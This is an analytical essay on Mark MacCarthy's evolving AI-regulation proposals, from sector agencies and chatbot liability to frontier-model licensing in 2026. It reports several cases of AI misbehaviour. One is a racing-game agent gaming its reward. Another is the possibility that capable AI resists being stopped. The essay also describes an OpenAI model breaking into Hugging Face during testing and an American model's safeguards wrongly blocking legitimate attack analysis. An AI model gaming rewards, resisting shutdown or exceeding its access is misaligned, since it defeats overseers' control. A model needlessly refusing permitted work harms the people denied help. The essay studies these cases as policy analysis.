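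MacCarthy may be too calm about presidents dismissing commissioners. A bipartisan commission is valuable partly because its minority can object in public, and a president can now dismiss that minority. In 2025, Trump fired two Democratic commissioners at the FTC and three at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. MacCarthy notes that a president who fires too many members may leave a commission without a quorum, but this doesn't constrain a president whose own appointees are enough for a quorum.

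Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that since Congress can no longer create an independent AI agency, part of the work should go to private auditors whom the president cannot fire, with a federal agency overseeing them. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, neither sector agencies nor a single AI regulator has an advantage in independence, because the president can dismiss the heads of either.

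In June 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In Malamud and Kerry's *Around the halls* (2024), a collection of reactions from Brookings scholars, MacCarthy argued that Congress could still give an agency broad powers over AI or privacy if it did so "with absolute clarity". A court would then check that the agency had acted reasonably and within those powers, but could not substitute its own judgement. His list of industries suits the requirement for clarity well, but the provision for adding new industries would need careful drafting.

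The ruling is harder on agencies that apply old laws to new tools, as the consumer finance bureau did with opaque lending algorithms. MacCarthy accepted that judges would second-guess agencies whose statutes are ambiguous. In the same collection, Tom Wheeler pointed out that legislators often need vague wording to win votes, and that such wording helps agencies keep up with technology. The ruling therefore increases sector agencies' need for new statutes and makes those statutes harder to pass.

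### Who is liable when a chatbot gives medical advice?

In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) proposed a way to hold general-purpose providers accountable without a new agency. He was responding to a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. He argued that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice, guidance or recommendations whenever a human would be liable for giving them. The company would also have any free speech defence available to a human speaker.

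Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin hurts her back and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot tells her it is safe without asking what other medicines she takes, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

If her doctor had consulted the chatbot and passed on its answer, MacCarthy would hold the doctor responsible, just as if no AI had been involved. Because she asked the chatbot directly, he would treat the company as practising medicine without a licence. On that reasoning, the company would be at fault even if the answer had been correct. But he also writes that companies must either make sure such answers are not dangerous or stop their chatbots from giving them, which implies that safe answers are allowed. He does not draw the line he would need between general health information and advice to a particular patient.

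The malpractice test is more useful. Under it, a court would consider whether a doctor who gave the same answer would have fallen below the profession's standards. Here the doctor probably would have, because a competent one asks about other medicines before recommending a painkiller. The court could reach that conclusion without working out how the model produced its answer. But the result depends on comparing the model to a doctor, since a neighbour who gave her the same bad advice would not normally be liable. MacCarthy chooses the doctor because a human would need a licence to provide the service, so his test depends on the licensing argument he left unfinished.

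MacCarthy doesn't think the company can defend itself with a notice telling users not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice. He compares this to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not depend on them. Product liability law requires products to be reasonably safe for their foreseeable uses, and he thinks anyone can foresee that people will ask medical questions of a chatbot that converses like a human. There may also be no notice, since a study he cites found warnings in fewer than 1% of models' answers to medical questions in 2025.

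A company's best defence would be that it could not foresee the harm. Wang and colleagues note that the law seldom holds makers of general-purpose products liable for what people do with them, so a telephone company is not liable for crimes planned over the phone. They add that a developer may foresee the general field of use but not a particular outcome. MacCarthy has a fair answer in the case of the woman with the bad back, because the chatbot company's product composed the advice itself, which a telephone company does not do.

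The answer is weaker if she used another company's health app built on the model. MacCarthy's principle applies to whoever provides the chatbot, which would be the app company. But the app company might have introduced the fault into a sound model, or the developer might have supplied a faulty one that no one downstream could fix. Wang and colleagues expect such cases to be slow and expensive, because once a company has adapted a model, a court cannot easily separate that company's work from the developer's.

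Under MacCarthy's principle, she would have a claim against a company that no medical regulator supervises. The principle would do little for the rejected loan applicant, who received no advice and may never learn that a model was involved. It also takes effect only after someone has been hurt, although he called for early rules in 2020. The threat of lawsuits may make companies careful, but damages are a poor remedy if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Wang and colleagues make an exception for such risks. They would allow rules based on a model's technical features if the danger is severe and plausible, if it stems from the technology itself, if rules on use are impractical, and if the benefits of the technical rules outweigh the harm they could do.

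## Why did he come to support licences and testing for frontier models?

In July 2025 MacCarthy thought policymakers should spend most of their time on AI's immediate harms and leave any threat to human survival for later. He accepted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) that the threat was real. Developers sometimes describe a task badly, and the system then does what they asked for instead of what they wanted. In one experiment, an agent trained to score points in a racing game went round in circles collecting them and ignored the finish. A mistake like that does limited damage in a narrow system, but if a system were far more capable than people, it might resist their attempts to stop it. MacCarthy wrote that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence.

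He thought there was plenty of time. Bigger training runs were producing smaller gains, and he saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. He was discussing *AI 2027*, which forecast that agents would become very good at AI research by the end of 2025 and then improve themselves faster and faster.

This part of the article now looks outdated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person and then checks whether a model can complete it. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Most of these tasks involve software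 and have answers that a computer can check. Models do less well on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR also looked at whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,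 so outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly.

These findings cannot explain why MacCarthy changed his position, because he had already endorsed licences and testing by August. Neither of his 2026 articles mentions the 2025 one or describes a change of mind. The reasons they give for acting are two events from that summer, the government's sudden restriction of Anthropic's models and a break-in by an OpenAI model during a test.

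### The embargo on Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second model, Fable, which ended public access to both. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until officials cleared a broad launch in July.

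Within weeks, the Trump administration had gone from opposing any AI regulation to shutting down the most advanced models (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, wanted Congress to replace these "haphazard lurches" with a statute.

Beier and MacCarthy made a similar argument at the end of July. They called the government's practice a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" and wanted Congress to set the rules instead. This is a good argument for limiting the president's discretion, but Congress could also do that by barring officials from approving models at all. The case for licences therefore also depends on the premise that some models are too dangerous to release without being examined first.

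They could build on two pieces of legislation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would require outside audits of frontier developers. Illinois had just enacted the first requirement for annual third-party audits of large AI models, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How a model would get its licence

Under Beier and MacCarthy's plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another neutral technical agency would write safety standards for frontier models, with advice from industry, academics and civil society groups. Once a company finished a new model, an approved independent firm would audit it against those standards. The government would have a set time to respond to the audit, and if it did nothing, the audit would count as approved. A government entity designated by Congress would issue the licence. Companies that seriously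 broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties.

The deadline comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the law on merger notifications. Companies planning a large merger tell the government and can go ahead after a waiting period unless officials ask for more information or sue. A similar deadline would stop officials from holding up a model by ignoring the paperwork. But Beier and MacCarthy do not say what happens if the audit finds a serious fault and officials miss the deadline. They also do not say whether the government could refuse a licence on its own or would have to persuade a court, as it must to block a merger. The licence would resemble approval of a new drug if the government could refuse it alone, but would be much less strict if a court had to agree.

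The audits would cover three risks:

- **Cybersecurity:** automated cyberwarfare, disruption of critical infrastructure and large data breaches.
- **Biological risks:** the creation of new viruses and help with designing biological weapons.
- **Loss of control:** harmful action by an AI system that people cannot meaningfully oversee or stop.

The House draft treats a model's developer and the company that deploys it as separate parties. Beier and MacCarthy reject the distinction because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both develop and deploy models, and because companies could use it to shift responsibility to each other. They would apply the rules to whoever provides the model to the public.

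That rule is simple to apply when OpenAI offers ChatGPT, but less so when a small company sells a health app that runs on OpenAI's model. If the app company counts as a provider, it might be responsible for biological weapons tests it cannot run. If it does not, the law has to distinguish it from OpenAI, which brings back much of the distinction they wanted to remove.

Congress would also have to bring export controls under the same standards. Otherwise the president could withdraw a licensed model by letter, as happened to Anthropic's models, which had no licence.

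### The same test for Chinese models

MacCarthy's August article in Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, dealt with a different dispute, over Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could download and modify it. American officials accused the company of copying from Anthropic and considered restricting Chinese models.

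MacCarthy thought a claim of theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products. For safety, he wanted every frontier model to pass the same tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. Testing would continue afterwards, and a model could be removed from the market if testers found a new fault. He pointed out that China already screens models before release, although its officials check for forbidden content.

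He called the question urgent because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI found out only afterwards. Hugging Face tried to use an American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly classified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face got its analysis from a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers instead. MacCarthy used this to show that a ban on Chinese models would deprive American companies of something useful.

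The break-in supports his proposed licence less well. It happened during testing, so a rule that applies only when a company offers a model to the public would have come too late. More compulsory tests could create more chances for such accidents. The standards would have to cover how companies contain their models during development, as well as what the finished models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose another approach, in which frontier laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

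MacCarthy left open who should do the testing. He mentioned an industry body under federal supervision and the House draft's plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, to run a network of vetted auditors. He thought a neutral international agency might ultimately be best, and he suggested inviting China to help build it. In July he and Beier had written that Congress had to act first because international agreements seemed years away.

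### Which models, and whose rules?

Beier and MacCarthy criticise leaders for swinging between self-regulation and "strict pre-market approvals", but the compulsory licence they propose is also a pre-market approval. They could reply that it is not strict, because private firms do the audits, the audits cover only a few risks, and a model is approved if the regulator does not respond. Even so, a company that fails the audit cannot sell its model.

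They also don't define who needs a licence. They call computing-power thresholds, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, arbitrary because these do not measure risk. That is fair, but a company knows the computing-power figure before anyone tests the model. If the law applied only to dangerous models, officials would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, considers computing power a workable proxy but wants definitions to follow capabilities as the technology changes. Congress could combine the two by using computing power to decide which models get a short preliminary test, and the results to decide which need a full audit.

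Beier and MacCarthy's proposal also has a gap on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. They want federal law alone to govern the risks from biological weapons and cybersecurity, while states would keep their consumer protection, privacy and injury laws. The preemption clause omits loss of control, the third risk in the licence, and they do not explain why.

The omission would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Only federal rules would apply if a court called the break-in a cybersecurity failure, but a state could apply its own rules if the court called it a loss of control. It is also unclear how much of the Illinois law, which they praise, would survive.

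### Would a licence protect the public or the big companies?

Tom Wheeler had argued against licences in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). At the Federal Communications Commission, he had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, licences kept competitors out, and the companies that held them used their economic power to weaken the public duties attached. He wanted his proposed agency to hold all AI providers, large or small, to common standards.

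The comparison with the airwaves is limited. Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a regulator has to turn some applicants away, whereas an AI regulator could license every model that passes an audit. The audit would still cost money, and established companies would have more influence over the standards, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it audited. MacCarthy himself recognised that regulation could protect established companies from competition. He suspected that Anthropic's policy on Chinese models would remove its main open-source competitors, but he still endorsed the company's call to test all sufficiently capable models.

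Wheeler's point about open models is harder to answer. He compared them to pirate radio stations, which need no permission to broadcast. Once Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, withdrawing the model from the American market does not delete anyone's copy, and users can change it after it has passed its tests. For now, regulators could put pressure on the cloud companies that rent out the computers needed to run it, because the model is far too large for an ordinary laptop's memory. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. That pressure would stop working if smaller models became equally dangerous.

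An administration could also use the licence against its enemies. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an agency with the power to approve AI models would probably punish companies out of political favour, and that the danger is greater because AI produces speech. Beier and MacCarthy's answer is to have a technical agency set the standards and to put the rules in a statute, which would leave less room for favouritism than the secret arrangements of 2026. But the deadline protects a company only from officials who do nothing. A hostile administration could refuse the licence before the deadline, so the company would also need written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, neither of which the plan mentions.

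### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement on 14 July, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

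In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see a conflict of interest in industry funding. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from the people who write the standards. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, which undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The same concern applies to Beier and MacCarthy's auditors, since their plan does not say who would choose or pay them.

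Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the tests are ready. They write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that a certificate soon goes out of date when a model keeps changing. They would certify a company's procedures and monitor its systems continuously. MacCarthy's call for continued testing partly addresses these doubts, but he is more confident than the science justifies when he claims that passing the tests would reduce the risk "to a manageable level".

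A private body that can keep a product off the market raises a constitutional problem too. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) explains that Congress generally cannot give coercive power to private parties unless public officials supervise them. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case. Frazier sees no easy solution, because each layer of government review brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

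This objection largely doesn't apply to Beier and MacCarthy's proposal, because the government would issue the licence. It would apply if officials relied on the auditors without checking for themselves, since a private firm's failing grade would then keep the model off the market.

Frazier would divide frontier testing among several private bodies, each supervised by an existing agency. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise one and the health department another, while CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards. In taking a sectoral approach, this plan is closer to MacCarthy's earlier view than the licence he came to support is. It works less well for loss of control, which Frazier lists among the real risks but assigns to no agency.

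### One hiring tool under three proposals

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor built it on another company's frontier model, and the software ranks women below equally qualified men.

Under the approach in MacCarthy's 2020 article, the vendor would have had to test whether the scores matter for the job and whether they disadvantage women, and the employer would have had to explain rejections. He was mainly interested in the hiring decision, whatever technology was behind it.

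The agency powers he backed in October 2023 would also have let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission inspect the tool, and perhaps the frontier model behind it. But he still doubted that a regulator could approve such a model for every use.

Under the 2026 plan, the frontier model's developer would need a licence before the vendor could use the model. Auditors would check whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons and look for signs that people could lose control of it. They would not check how it ranks women, so the model could pass and the hiring tool could still discriminate. Beier and MacCarthy would leave existing employment laws in place, and a rejected applicant would still depend on them. They do not repeat MacCarthy's call for stronger sector agencies, and the commission has retreated from the kind of discrimination case she would need to bring.

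The licence therefore adds a check on the model and keeps his earlier proposals for hiring. The biggest change is in where he thinks the danger arises, which in 2023 was almost entirely in how AI is used. A model that breaks out of a test has done harm before any customer uses it, and a model that can help design a virus is dangerous whichever industry it was meant for.

His choice of institution changed less. In 2023 he had already mentioned NIST as a possible starting point for a body to approve models, and in 2026 he proposed that it write the standards. But the licensing body would have authority over a class of AI models regardless of their use, so he now accepts a form of single AI regulator for those models and those three risks.

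### Federal policy in December 2026

Congress has not passed the licensing law he and Beier asked for. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In September the administration also reached an agreement with leading AI companies, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding.

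On 3 December the White House met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

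Both the accord and MacCarthy's plan involve outside audits, but the accord has no licence or statutory penalties behind it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they receive.
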